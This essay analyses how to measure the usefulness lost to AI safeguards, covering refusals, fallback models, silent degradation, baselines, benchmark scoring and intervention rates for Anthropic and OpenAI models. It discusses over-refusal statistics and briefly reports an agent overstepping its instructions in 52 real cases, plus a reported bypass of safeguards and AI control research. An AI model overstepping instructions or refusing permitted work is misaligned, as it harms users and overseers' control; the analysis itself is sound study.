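# Measuring the usefulness cost of safety interventions on AI systems

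## Safety interventions and how engineers count lost service

Companies that run capable AI systems put safeguards around them. These are programs that monitor requests and the system's answers or actions, and rules for what happens when something looks dangerous. A safety intervention is any action by a safeguard that changes what the AI system would otherwise have done. Some interventions stop a person who is trying to make a weapon, while others affect a biology student doing homework. Engineers call an intervention a false positive when nobody wanted the safeguard to stop the request. The usefulness cost of safeguards is the value that users lose because the safeguards are there. Its size depends on the baseline, which is whatever the safeguarded system is compared with, such as the same model without safeguards.

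When AI companies report how much usefulness is lost to safety interventions, they tend to give simple figures, like the share of conversations in which a safeguard acted. Operators of power stations and large web services have measured lost service for decades and have already run into many of the ways simple figures can mislead.

### Kinds of intervention

The simplest safety intervention is a refusal, or block. A programmer who asks Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for help with a security flaw may get only the line "This content can't be shown". OpenAI explains on a help page that the notice comes from an automated system and does not by itself mean that the user broke a rule. The user loses the answer and any time spent rewording the question.

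Switching to a fallback model is usually milder. The fallback is a less capable model that answers when a safeguard stops the main one. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answer most questions about biology and chemistry, with a notice to the user, and called this "a far better experience than an outright refusal". That is surely true for someone asking how enzymes work, but the weaker model may be more of a loss to someone designing a gene therapy.

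Human approval means that the system waits until a person agrees to its next step. For a long time, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file, and work stopped until someone responded. Automated checks can cause delays too. OpenAI holds back some answers on cybersecurity and biology while an extra check runs, and may offer a retry on a faster, weaker model in the meantime. If an account sends many requests that look risky, the check may apply for a while to everything the account sends, including questions unrelated to either subject.

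A halt stops the system altogether. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a small halt. In auto mode, an automated check replaces the approval prompts. If it rejects three actions in a row, or twenty in total, the software stops the model and asks the user what to do, or ends the process if there is no screen to ask on. OpenAI's developer guide *Cybersecurity checks* describes a much larger halt. When suspicious traffic passes a threshold, OpenAI may revoke access to a model, and the customer must appeal to get it back before a seven-day period ends. If the customer has not given each of its users a separate identifier, the whole organisation can lose access because of one person's requests. OpenAI acknowledges that the system will occasionally flag legitimate security research.

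Silent degradation occurs when a safeguard makes an answer worse without telling the user. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reported a case from the launch of Fable 5. The model's 319-page safety document disclosed that some requests about advanced AI development would go to a less capable model without notice. AI researchers complained, and the day after the launch Anthropic apologised, said "We made the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the switch visible, though it kept the restriction. A company can count refusals from its logs, and its customers can count their own, but nobody outside the company can count silent switches. A user who gets a poor answer because of one may conclude that the model is bad at the task.

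### Why the size of the cost matters

*Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, an essay from the AI risk research group Redwood Research, describes how a developer chooses safeguards. The developer will give up only so much usefulness for safety, and within that limit it adopts the safeguards that remove the most risk per unit of usefulness lost. Anyone who wants more safety can invent safeguards that remove more risk for the same loss, or persuade the developer to accept a larger loss, up to not deploying a model at all.

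When a developer compares safeguards by the risk removed per point of usefulness lost, an error in measuring the loss can reverse the choice. For example, a developer willing to lose 1% of usefulness might compare two hypothetical safeguards. The first blocks requests outright, which removes 40% of some risk and loses 1% of usefulness, all of it recorded in the logs. The second quietly weakens answers, which removes 30% of the risk and loses 1.5% of usefulness, but the logs show a loss of only 0.5% because nobody records the weakened answers. The developer picks the second because it appears to remove 60 points of risk per point of usefulness lost, against 40 for the first, when it actually removes 20. Users lose more usefulness than the developer intended, and the risk falls by less than it would have with the first safeguard. Overestimating the loss also does harm, since it can lead a developer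 to reject a good safeguard.

Developers take lost usefulness into account at least some of the time. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's work on classifiers, which screen conversations for misuse. An earlier version added 23% to computing and refused 0.38% of live traffic. The researchers write that these drawbacks "limited the deployment viability" of the system. Their new version flagged 0.05% of live traffic in a trial that ran alongside the real service, and used less than a fortieth of the computing of one of their intermediate designs. With Fable 5, Anthropic knowingly accepted a loss of usefulness, writing that it wanted a safe release as soon as possible, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards".

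Occasionally a change improves both safety and usefulness. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary approval prompts. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while the automated check caught 89% of the same commands. Among business customers, users of the automated check also shipped about 25% more pull requests (batches of code changes submitted for review). The 25% figure deserves some suspicion, since the busiest programmers may have been the first to switch and Anthropic is promoting its own product. Still, if the direction is right, manual approval reduced productivity by constantly interrupting people, and it stopped few dangerous commands. These comparisons are with average users, however, and Anthropic granted that auto mode is arguably a step back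 for someone who reviews every action carefully. In an earlier test on 52 real cases of the agent overstepping its instructions, the check missed 17%.

The argument holds only under certain conditions, which the essay states. It fits a "rushed reasonable developer", who shares all the beliefs and values of the person asking for safety but cannot stop, perhaps because a competitor is a year behind and it would be disastrous if that competitor took the lead. It also fits some developers who care much less about the risks but have to bargain with people who care more, such as valued employees who might quit. Those employees can extract changes up to some total burden on the developer, and they choose which ones. In both cases, the safety advocate's view of what reduces risk determines which safeguards the developer adopts.

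Pressure from third parties breaks that link. A company criticised by staff with half-formed opinions will adopt whatever calms them most easily. One that answers to outside risk assessors will work on the points those assessors can justify to their own audience. Legislators have to choose countermeasures in advance and tend to favour ones an outsider can verify, and lobbyists then change the text. A legal cap on the yearly risk of an AI takeover would in principle restore efficient choices, but Redwood Research considers one unlikely. The author expects companies to run risks of something like 10% or 20% a year, and thinks a government that believed this would do something much more drastic than negotiate over the percentage. Effort can also go into safety theatre, measures that look protective but do little. The author suspects that these messier cases matter more than the tidy ones, and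 that lost usefulness may explain less than half of what a company can be brought to accept in them.

All this weakens the argument as a prediction of what developers will do. Sound measurements of lost usefulness are still necessary, and may matter even more. A regulator considering whether to require a safeguard has to ask what users would lose, and the company that would have to install it often holds most of the data.

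"Usefulness" is also defined somewhat loosely. Redwood Research offers several definitions, including one based on speed, in which a safeguard might reduce usefulness as much as a 20% slowdown of everything the developer does. Research on AI control, which looks for ways to use models safely even if they are untrustworthy, generally compares task success with and without safeguards. Neither measure is quite the same as what a paying customer loses when an answer arrives late or comes from a weaker model.

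### Availability

Reliability engineers start from a ratio:

availability = good service ÷ total demanded service

*Meaningful Availability* (Hauer, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2020), a Google paper about the company's office software, gives this as the general form of every availability measure. The measures differ in what they count as service, which is usually time or requests.

If a system is always either working or broken, two averages are enough to describe its behavior over time. The mean time to failure (MTTF) is how long the system runs before it breaks, and the mean time to recovery (MTTR) is how long it then stays broken.

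availability = MTTF ÷ (MTTF + MTTR)

A service that runs for 199 hours on average and then takes one hour to recover has an availability of 199 ÷ 200, or 99.5%. That is 3.6 hours of lost service in a 30-day month of 720 hours. A service that runs for 1,990 hours on average and then takes ten hours to recover has the same availability.

Counting requests can understate lost service, because people send fewer requests when a service fails. Hauer and colleagues imagine a service that is down for three hours and then up for three. Suppose users send 1,000 requests an hour while it works and 100 an hour while it is down, because most of them give up. Then 3,000 of 3,300 requests succeed, and measured availability is 91% even though the service was down half the time. The "demanded" part of the formula is hard to measure because the people who gave up still wanted the service. So does a chemist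 who has learned not to ask a particular AI model chemistry questions.

Downtime is even harder to measure when a system can be partly working. Large web services are almost never completely up or completely down, so a company that wants to report hours of downtime has to choose a threshold. Google's service agreement for its office software set it at a 5% error rate for users. Under that rule, as Hauer and colleagues point out, an error rate of 5% counts the same as one of 0.0001%, and 5.1% counts the same as 99%. On its public status page, the code-hosting company GitHub instead counts the full length of a major outage as downtime, 30% of the length of a partial outage, and none of the time spent in "degraded performance". This is less abrupt than a single threshold, but a service could run in degraded performance for the whole 90 days that the page covers and still show 100% uptime.

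Engineers call such a state a degraded mode, meaning that the system works, but less well than normal. Many safety interventions leave an AI service in this state. If safeguards sent every request to the fallback model for a month, every user would still get an answer without an error, and the service could get a perfect score for the month under both Google's threshold and GitHub's weights. Better tools include Google's user-uptime measure, which adds up good and bad minutes for each user separately, and the method power-plant operators use to convert hours at reduced output into equivalent lost hours. With either one, someone must still decide what counts as bad service and how bad it is.

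### Four tests for a figure

Two of the three criteria that Hauer and colleagues set for an availability figure are that it be meaningful and proportional. A meaningful figure captures what users experience, which a count of classifier alarms doesn't do if most alarms change nothing that a user would see. A proportional figure changes in proportion to what users get, and the 5% threshold is far from doing so.

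It should also be actionable, meaning it helps the people running the system understand why a period went wrong. A single monthly number seldom does this. The paper compares ten seconds of trouble at the top of every hour with six hours of trouble at peak time once a quarter. Both add up to six hours over 90 days, but users can get through the ten-second interruptions by retrying, while the six-hour one takes up most of their working day.

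Figures for safeguards must also pass a fourth test, which is that they should be hard to game. Gaming a figure means improving it without improving what it is supposed to show. The Google paper mainly aims to help engineers find faults in their own systems, and an engineer who fudges a figure there mostly fools colleagues. An AI company that publishes how much usefulness its safeguards remove has more at stake. It would like the loss to look small while it is selling the model, and perhaps large while a legislature is debating whether to make the safeguard compulsory.

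Weighted downtime can be easy to manipulate. Under GitHub's weights, a ten-hour incident counts as ten hours, three hours or nothing, depending on its severity label, so a company that used the same scheme and chose its own labels could improve its record by relabelling incidents. A refusal rate can be manipulated too. A company can bring it to zero by switching to a weaker model, without telling users, whenever it would have refused. Users may well end up worse off, because users who are refused at least know to look for help elsewhere.

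## The baseline against which a loss is measured

Nobody can say how much usefulness a safeguard removes without first saying what users would have had otherwise. As a formula:

usefulness cost = baseline performance − deployed performance

Deployed performance is what users get from the system as the company offers it, with safeguards on. Baseline performance is what they would get from some alternative. Performance can be any measure of useful work, but for AI models it is usually the percentage of tasks a model completes on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems. A negative usefulness cost means users are better off with the safeguarded system than with the alternative.

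### Four baselines

The most direct baseline is the same model without safeguards. Since nothing else changes, any difference in performance comes from the safeguards. Outsiders can seldom make this comparison, because a company that thinks a model needs safeguards will not usually sell it without them. Anthropic offers something close with Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with the safeguards lifted in some areas. It gave a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers access to Mythos 5 on the day it launched Fable 5.

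Another possible baseline is the fallback model alone. Fable 5 costs twice as much as Opus 4.8 for the same amount of text, and a customer whose requests mostly fall back to Opus 4.8 might as well have bought that model.

Another baseline is the previous public model, which many customers were using the month before. When Fable 5 launched, Opus 4.8, then less than two weeks old, was both the previous public model and the fallback. The two can differ, since a company may keep an old model as its fallback long after releasing better ones.

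The last baseline is a later release, since the company could have held the model back until its safeguards bothered fewer people. This comparison has to cover a period of time, because customers would have only the old model while they waited.

Scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of programming and system administration tasks that a model carries out by typing commands, show how much the choice of baseline matters. In its launch documents, Anthropic reported 84.3% for Fable 5 with fallback, which is 3.7 points below Mythos 5 (88.0%) and 1.6 points above Opus 4.8 (82.7%).

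| Baseline | What users would have had | Baseline score | Usefulness cost of Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model without safeguards | Mythos 5 (nearest available) | 88.0% | 3.7 points |
| Fallback model alone | Opus 4.8 | 82.7% | −1.6 points |
| Previous public model | Opus 4.8 | 82.7% | −1.6 points |
| Later release with better safeguards | Opus 4.8 during the wait | 82.7% | −1.6 points while the wait lasts |

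The same deployment can be measured as a loss of 3.7 points or a gain of 1.6, depending on the baseline. An engineer trying to improve the safeguards needs the loss, which is roughly the most that better safeguards could recover on this test, while a customer deciding whether to upgrade cares about the gain.

Both scores should come from the same tester. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), a results page from an independent AI testing company, reports 80.52% for Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Subtracting that from Anthropic's 88.0% for Mythos 5 gives a loss of 7.5 points, twice the loss calculated from Anthropic's own scores for the two models. The extra loss probably comes from differences in how the two organisations ran the test.

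The baseline also changes as new models are released. In June, Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by about 8 points on one of Vals AI's coding benchmarks. By early August, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that on a different coding benchmark, CursorBench 3.2, Opus 5 scored 70% at $8.23 per task, while Fable 5 scored 70.5% at $17.32. On these figures, Fable 5's advantage over the cheaper alternative was much smaller in August than in June, even if Fable 5 itself had not changed.

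### Releasing early with broad safeguards

Anthropic has defended its strictest safeguards by comparing them with a delayed release. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative to blocking almost all biology questions at launch was to delay general access "by weeks or months" while researchers taught the classifier to tell harmless biology from dangerous biology. The post appeared on 7 August, 59 days after the launch, and announced a new classifier that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests.

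If Anthropic had waited those 59 days, a student with questions about cell division and a programmer would both have spent them using Opus 4.8. With the early launch, Opus 4.8 still answered most of the student's questions under the broad safeguards, but the programmer could use Fable 5 for most of their work. The early release therefore helped the programmer and left the student about where they were. This is a strong defence of the launch date, provided that the safeguards made the early release safe.

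Comparison with a delayed release is a weaker defence of the safeguards themselves. Anthropic might also have started refining the classifier sooner, or given vetted biologists access on the first day. Outsiders also can't check how long the delay would have been. Releasing a model with almost any safeguard looks more useful than not releasing it, so a company that always used this baseline would almost never have to report a loss.

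After the August update, requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a fallback model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Drug designers had gained little in their own field from either the early release or the improved safeguards.

### How to score a question the model refuses

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, another DeepLearning.AI article, describes how Fable 5's safeguards interfered with tests that several organisations ran in June 2026. In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 automatically answered any request that the safeguards flagged. Developers using Anthropic's API got a refusal unless they had switched on this fallback. Testers therefore had to decide whether an answer from Opus 4.8 should count towards Fable 5's score.

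Vals AI scored Fable 5 both with the fallback answers included and with refusals counted as failures. The score on the company's main index barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%, but the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, which moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th. A reader who saw only the index scores would therefore underestimate the effect of the safeguards. The index covers work in which Fable 5 seldom refused, or in which Opus 4.8, the fallback model, seldom answered correctly after a refusal. Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity.

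Together with a third score, the two GPQA figures narrow down the usefulness cost, which neither gives alone. Vals AI's *Claude Opus 4.8* reports a score of 92.42% for the fallback model alone. Fable 5 with fallback scored 0.8 points higher, which is well within the margin of error of about 2 points on each score. The model without safeguards could not have scored above 100%, so the safeguards lowered accuracy by at most 6.8 points for someone with the fallback switched on. The 37.6-point drop is more than five times that. It is a real loss for a developer whose program receives a refusal and has no other model to send the question to, but it greatly exaggerates the loss for everyone else.

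Artificial Analysis (2026), a testing company that had helped Anthropic evaluate Fable 5 before launch, published only blended scores, which include the fallback answers. It ranked Fable 5 first on its Intelligence Index with a score of 64.9, and reported that Opus 4.8 had answered about 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge, Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on 9% of questions and scored 53%, at least 7 points higher than Opus 4.8 alone.

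That lead must have come almost entirely from the 91% of questions that Fable 5 answered, because Opus 4.8 answered the flagged 9%. A lead of 7 points overall means a lead of about 7.7 points on those 91%. If Fable 5 would have had the same lead on the flagged questions, the safeguards lowered its overall score by about 0.7 points. That is only a guess, since the flagged questions were probably heavy on biology and chemistry, where Fable 5's advantage may be larger or smaller than elsewhere.

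A blended score suits people who use the model in Anthropic's apps, because it reflects the mixture of answers they receive. It also suits Anthropic, because any improvement in Opus 4.8 raises Fable 5's score. The extreme case is ProgramBench, a coding benchmark on which the safeguards stopped Fable 5 on every task and Opus 4.8 answered instead. Fable 5 still ranked first, as BestHub's *How Fable 5 Refused All 200 Questions Yet Still Ranked First* points out.

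Counting refusals as failures is useful for developers who have no fallback and for anyone who wants to know how much of the score comes from the main model. It also benefits Anthropic's competitors. Its weakness is that a good answer from a slightly weaker model scores the same as no answer.

Even under a fixed scoring rule, a deployed model's performance can depend on the harness, the software that connects the model to its files and tools. The biology software company LatchBio tested Fable 5.1, the version released in September, on a benchmark called SpatialBench-Verified. The model refused 49.3% of the time in a harness called Pi and 16.8% of the time in Claude Code. Opus 5, however, refused more often in Claude Code than in Pi on all the benchmarks outside biosecurity. Reports of a safeguarded model's benchmark score should therefore name the harness, and a comparison that changes both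 the safeguards and the harness is weak evidence of the safeguards' effect.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known set of abstract reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluation of Fable 5 because Anthropic required every user to let it keep their requests and the answers for 30 days. The foundation did not want to hand over its secret test questions. A hospital or law firm might refuse to use the model for similar reasons, and no benchmark would measure the benefit it lost.

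### Diverted tasks are different from the rest

A third scoring rule separates the tasks that the main model completed alone from those that the safeguards diverted to the fallback. This rule suits researchers who want to know how good the main model is, but readers can easily mistake the difference between the two groups for the effect of the safeguards.

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han et al., 2026) introduced a benchmark of projects that professionals had already completed at work, in 55 fields from finance to engineering. The model works on a virtual computer, and a program checks the result against the expert's answer. When the benchmark's evaluators ran Fable 5 in Claude Code, the safeguards switched some tasks to Opus 4.8 partway through. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports pass rates of 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 did alone, 17.6% on switched tasks and 22.0% overall.

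The safeguards' effect on the diverted tasks could be larger or smaller than 5.2 points, because the classifiers did not divert tasks at random. They diverted science tasks, which they labelled "cybersecurity or biology", and Fable 5 might have done better or worse on those than on other tasks even without safeguards. The safeguards lowered the pass rate by almost nothing if Fable 5 would otherwise have passed 18% of the diverted tasks, and by over 10 points if it would have passed 28%.

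GPT-5.5's results offer a partial check. Running in OpenAI's Codex, it passed 23.8% of the tasks that Fable 5 handled alone and 24.0% of all tasks, so it must have done about as well on the diverted tasks as on the others, or very slightly better. This suggests that the diverted tasks were not harder in general and that switching to a weaker model did hurt performance. But GPT-5.5 may have different strengths from Fable 5, and only a run of Mythos 5 on the same tasks would settle the question.

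There is also a problem with the reported numbers. The article has Fable 5 refusing about 35% of tasks. If 35% of tasks had a pass rate of 17.6% and the other 65% had a pass rate of 22.8%, the overall rate would be 21.0%:

0.65 × 22.8 + 0.35 × 17.6 = 21.0

The diverted share would have to be about 15% to produce the reported 22.0%, and rounding cannot explain a difference that large. Extra refusals that ended with no answer cannot explain it either, because they would lower the overall rate, and the reported rate is already too high. The evaluators may have counted refusals on one set of tasks and pass rates on another, but the article does not give the task counts needed to check this. The 35% is best left out of any calculation until someone explains it.

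The figures for the September model do add up, and they show the same kind of gap. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives scores with and without credit for tasks where the fallback assisted. The largest effect was on SRE Bench, where the fallback assisted on 195 of 262 tasks. Removing credit for those tasks lowered the score from 22.90% (60 passes) to 10.69% (28 passes). The model therefore passed 28 of the 67 tasks it did alone (41.8%), while 32 of the 195 assisted runs passed (16.4%).

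On Terminal-Bench 2.1 the same arithmetic gives 86.5% for tasks without assistance and 69.6% for the 23 tasks with it. These large gaps of 25 and 17 points have the same flaw as the 5.2 points, because nobody knows how Fable 5.1 would have done on the assisted tasks alone. When Vals AI counted assisted tasks as failures, its main index fell by only about one point, from 67.87% to 66.85%.

### One model under two sets of safeguards

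Running one model on the same tasks under two sets of safeguards avoids this problem. Anthropic's September release made that possible, since Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as a single model with different safeguards. On a newer benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its public safeguards on and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, according to Anthropic's announcement as reported in Kelly's *Claude Fable 5.1*. Kelly's company sells safeguards meant to run alongside Anthropic's, but the trade publication TechSpot reported the same two scores.

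The difference is 5.1 points, so the public safeguards kept the model from completing about one in twelve of the tasks it would otherwise have completed. TechSpot also reported that Fable 5 scored 42% on the same test. With the public safeguards, Fable 5.1 therefore scored nearly 14 points higher than Fable 5, even though it scored 5.1 points lower than its own less restricted version.

This is the cleanest measurement of the loss so far, but Mythos 5.1 still has some safeguards, so the full loss could be higher. Terminal-Bench involves a lot of the low-level computer work that cybersecurity classifiers are likely to flag, so someone who uses the model to edit contracts would probably lose much less. Both scores come from Anthropic, which does not appear to have published the same pair for the next version, Fable 5.2.

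The gap between the June models depended heavily on the type of work. On SWE-bench Pro, which tests the ability to fix problems in real software, Mythos 5 scored 80.3% and Fable 5 scored 80%. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the gap was 3.7 percentage points. Digital Applied (2026), a guide to Anthropic's safety document, notes that 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts at that test fell back to Opus 4.8 partway through, and that Anthropic attributes the gap to this. If so, diverted attempts were on average about 18 percentage points less likely to succeed than they would have been with Mythos 5 (3.7 ÷ 0.209). This estimate compares performance on the same tasks, unlike the gaps between diverted and undiverted tasks.

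Researchers have long used the term "alignment tax" for the performance a model loses when its developer makes it safer, often meaning losses from training the model to behave well. In the 2026 comparisons between Fable and Mythos, the equivalent loss from added safeguards was between 0.3 and about 5 points, depending on the test.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* objects that neither kind of score settles how good Fable 5 is. A score without safeguards describes a product the public cannot buy, and a score with them may go out of date whenever Anthropic adjusts a classifier. Both points are fair, and both are reasons to publish the two scores side by side and repeat the test after each change. The difference between the scores is the loss due to the safeguards, even if neither score alone is much use to a customer.

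One such change has already shown up in a repeated test. Mercor, a company that makes tests and training data for AI developers, runs a software engineering benchmark called APEX-SWE. Its *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reported that Fable 5 scored 65.5% in June and Opus 4.8 scored 45.3%. Anthropic then suspended access to Fable 5 and later restored it with an extra cybersecurity classifier. When Mercor repeated the test, Fable 5 scored 54.8%.

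Almost all of the loss came from one half of the benchmark, which tests whether the model can find faults in a running system from its logs and other records. The score on that half fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. On the other half, which involves building and connecting systems, it fell by only 2 points. The June score had a margin of error of about 6 points, so chance may account for some of the overall drop, but the new classifier seems a much more likely cause because the loss was so concentrated in one type of work. Mercor stressed that Fable 5 still ranked first, 9.5 points ahead of Opus 4.8. Its lead in June had been 20.2 points, so on this benchmark customers lost about half of what they had gained by upgrading.

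## Intervention rate, or how often a safeguard acts

Benchmarks measure what safeguards cost on a fixed list of tasks. For everyday use, a company can publish an intervention rate, which anyone with access to the logs can calculate quickly:

intervention rate = interventions ÷ units of use

Both the numerator and the denominator of an intervention rate depend on choices about what to count. A company that counts only fallbacks to another model in the numerator misses other interventions. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes several. Opus 5 and its successor, Opus 5.5, block attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning without falling back to another model. A user who has turned off automatic switching sees the conversation pause instead, and a developer who has not set up a fallback on the API gets a refusal.

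### The choice of unit

The choice of denominator can greatly change the intervention rate. A turn is one request and its answer, and a session is a connected series of turns. A task is a piece of work with a definite goal, such as fixing a bug, and may take part of a session or several sessions. A user is one person or account over a stated period, such as a month. For units longer than a turn, the simplest convention is to count a unit as affected if a safeguard acted at least once within it.

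Suppose every turn has the same chance p of triggering a safeguard, and no turn affects any other. The chance that a session of n turns gets through untouched is then (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so:

share of sessions hit = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With a 0.25% chance per turn, this gives:

| Unit | Turns | Share hit |
|---|---|---|
| Turn | 1 | 0.25% |
| Short session | 20 | 4.9% |
| Long session | 200 | 39% |
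| User with twenty short sessions in a month | 400 | 63% |

All these figures describe the same safeguard, and a company could truthfully publish whichever it liked.

Averaging over sessions of different lengths also hides how often long sessions are interrupted. Suppose 95 of every 100 sessions are chats of 10 turns and the other five are coding jobs of 200 turns. If each turn has a 0.25% chance of triggering a safeguard, safeguards interrupt 2.5% of the chats and 39% of the coding jobs, or 4.3% of all sessions. But the five coding jobs contain 1,000 of the 1,950 turns, so more than half of the work happens in sessions with a 39% chance of interruption, while the published figure is still under 5%. *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a blog post by cozypet, raises the same problem with session rates for people who run long agent jobs.

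"Interventions per session" counts every intervention, not just the first. Cutting it by 60% may do little for heavy users. If each turn of a 200-turn job has a 2.5% chance of triggering a safeguard, such jobs average five interventions, and 99% have at least one. Reducing the chance to 1% cuts the average to two, but 87% still have at least one.

For a chat product, the rate per turn is probably the least misleading single figure, because a "session" can be anything from one question to several days of automated work. For agents, the rate per task is better, because an interruption at any step can spoil the whole job. In the per-task benchmark results from the previous section, more than a fifth of Fable 5's attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.1 fell back partway through, in the same month that Anthropic reported fallbacks in under 5% of sessions.

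### Why triggers come in clusters

The formula wrongly assumes that triggers are independent. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including stored memory, files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger them. If the user switches back to Fable 5 while the original request is still in the conversation, the same request may trigger another fallback. People also tend to stay on one subject, so a toxicologist who asks one question about toxicology is likely to ask another.

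The rate per session depends on how interventions cluster, so it can't be calculated from the rate per turn alone. Five interventions in 100 sessions of 20 turns each give a rate of 0.25% per turn, however they are distributed. The rate per session is 5% if they fall in five different sessions, but 1% if they all fall in one. The formula shows how much the unit can matter, but it isn't reliable for converting one published figure into another.

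Sticky fallback also lowers the count. After a switch, the conversation stays with the weaker model, so Fable 5's classifiers can no longer interrupt it.

### Fable 5's classifiers since June

At the launch on 9 June 2026, Anthropic said that Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training a competing model on Fable 5's answers. The cybersecurity classifiers covered not only writing attack code but also other stages of an attack, such as reconnaissance. In biology, Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of weapons-related questions. It widened the block partly because the new model, without special training, had beaten specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's shell. That skill is useful in gene therapy but could help someone design a dangerous virus.

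Anthropic reported that requests fell back to Opus 4.8 in less than 5% of sessions on average, and that in the other sessions Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5.

Anthropic published the 5% figure on launch day, so the "early data" behind it must predate the model's public release. Anthropic did not say whose sessions it had counted, how long they were, or whether they included sessions from developers using the API. The early testers it named included the payments company Stripe and the trading firm IMC, where questions about viruses are presumably rare. The figure was a reasonable first estimate for similar customers but a weak one for everyone else.

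It soon went out of date. On 12 June, the US government placed export controls on the model after Amazon researchers reported a way around its safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced the model's return on 1 July with a new cybersecurity classifier, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. It did not say how much more often, although coding is one of the model's main uses. Fable 5's score fell by more than 10 points when Mercor repeated its benchmark, which suggests that the increase was large for at least some kinds of debugging.

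The August update instead cut biology-related fallbacks by 85%. Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the biology classifier should allow, worked with experts to describe harmless uses in detail, and retrained the classifier on new data. People asking about symptoms, lab results or school biology benefited the most.

The overall effect of an 85% cut in one category depends on that category's share of all fallbacks. The total would fall by 51% in a product where biology caused 60% of fallbacks, but by only 8.5% in a coding tool where biology caused 10%, and most users of that tool would not notice.

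Anthropic also changed its description of the 85%. In August it applied the figure to biology-related fallbacks in general. *Made with Fable 5.1*, the September launch post for the next version, applied it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. These are different quantities. Suppose 20 of every 100 biology fallbacks had come from professional research, which the classifier still diverts. An 85% cut in the other 80 would leave 12. With the 20 from research, 32 would remain, so biology fallbacks in general would have fallen by 68%.

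In the September post, Anthropic also announced that Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards than with the previous safeguards on Fable 5. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic said it expected the cybersecurity classifiers on Opus 5, a cheaper model, to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's.

| Date (2026) | Change | Published effect |
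|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 launches with broad classifiers | Fallback in under 5% of sessions |
| 1 July | New cybersecurity classifier | More harmless coding requests flagged, no figure |
| 7 August | Narrower biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| September | Fable 5.1 launches with narrower cybersecurity safeguards | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session |

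For every 100 times the cybersecurity safeguards on Fable 5 intervened, those on Fable 5.1 would intervene about 40 times on the same work, and those on Opus 5 about 15 times. Anthropic likewise states in the Fable 5.1 system card, the safety document for that model, that its safeguards are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. But only the launch figure is an absolute rate, and the July change raised that rate by an unknown amount, so outsiders cannot work out how often Fable 5.1 falls back.

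The newest models are harder still to judge because Anthropic does not appear to have published a session rate for Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, describes a "temporarily wider safety margin" in cybersecurity, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable's cybersecurity and biology safeguards as "strong". The help page for Opus 5 and 5.5 says only that "most requests" will not trigger a fallback, which would be true even if 49% did. Opus 5.5 also has biology classifiers similar to Fable 5's, while Opus 5 had none that caused fallbacks. A virologist who moved from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 would therefore meet biology fallbacks for the first time.

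### Averages and concentrated loss

An intervention rate under 5% can mean mild annoyance for everyone or a complete loss of usefulness for a few. Suppose all users were equally active, and 4% of them were biologists who triggered a fallback in every session while nobody else ever triggered one. The average rate would be 4%.

At launch, Fable 5 was closer to this extreme than the average suggests, because Anthropic intentionally blocked almost all biology questions. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* relays a complaint from the scientist Mike Famulare that the model switched on the first turn of essentially every session. This is one person's account, but it is consistent with the design. The classifiers also read memory and files, so a disease researcher with relevant notes on file could trigger a switch by typing a greeting.

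*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports two Vals AI scores for Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, that allow a firmer estimate of how often questions fall back to Opus 4.8. The score was 37.6 points lower without credit for fallback answers, so Opus 4.8 must have correctly answered 37.6% of the questions, and at least that many fell back. If Opus 4.8 was about as accurate on the diverted questions as it is on the whole test (92.42%), about 41% fell back. That is more than eight times the launch figure, although the launch figure is per session and this one is per question. For a graduate student in chemistry, the 41% is the better guide to how often fallbacks will happen.

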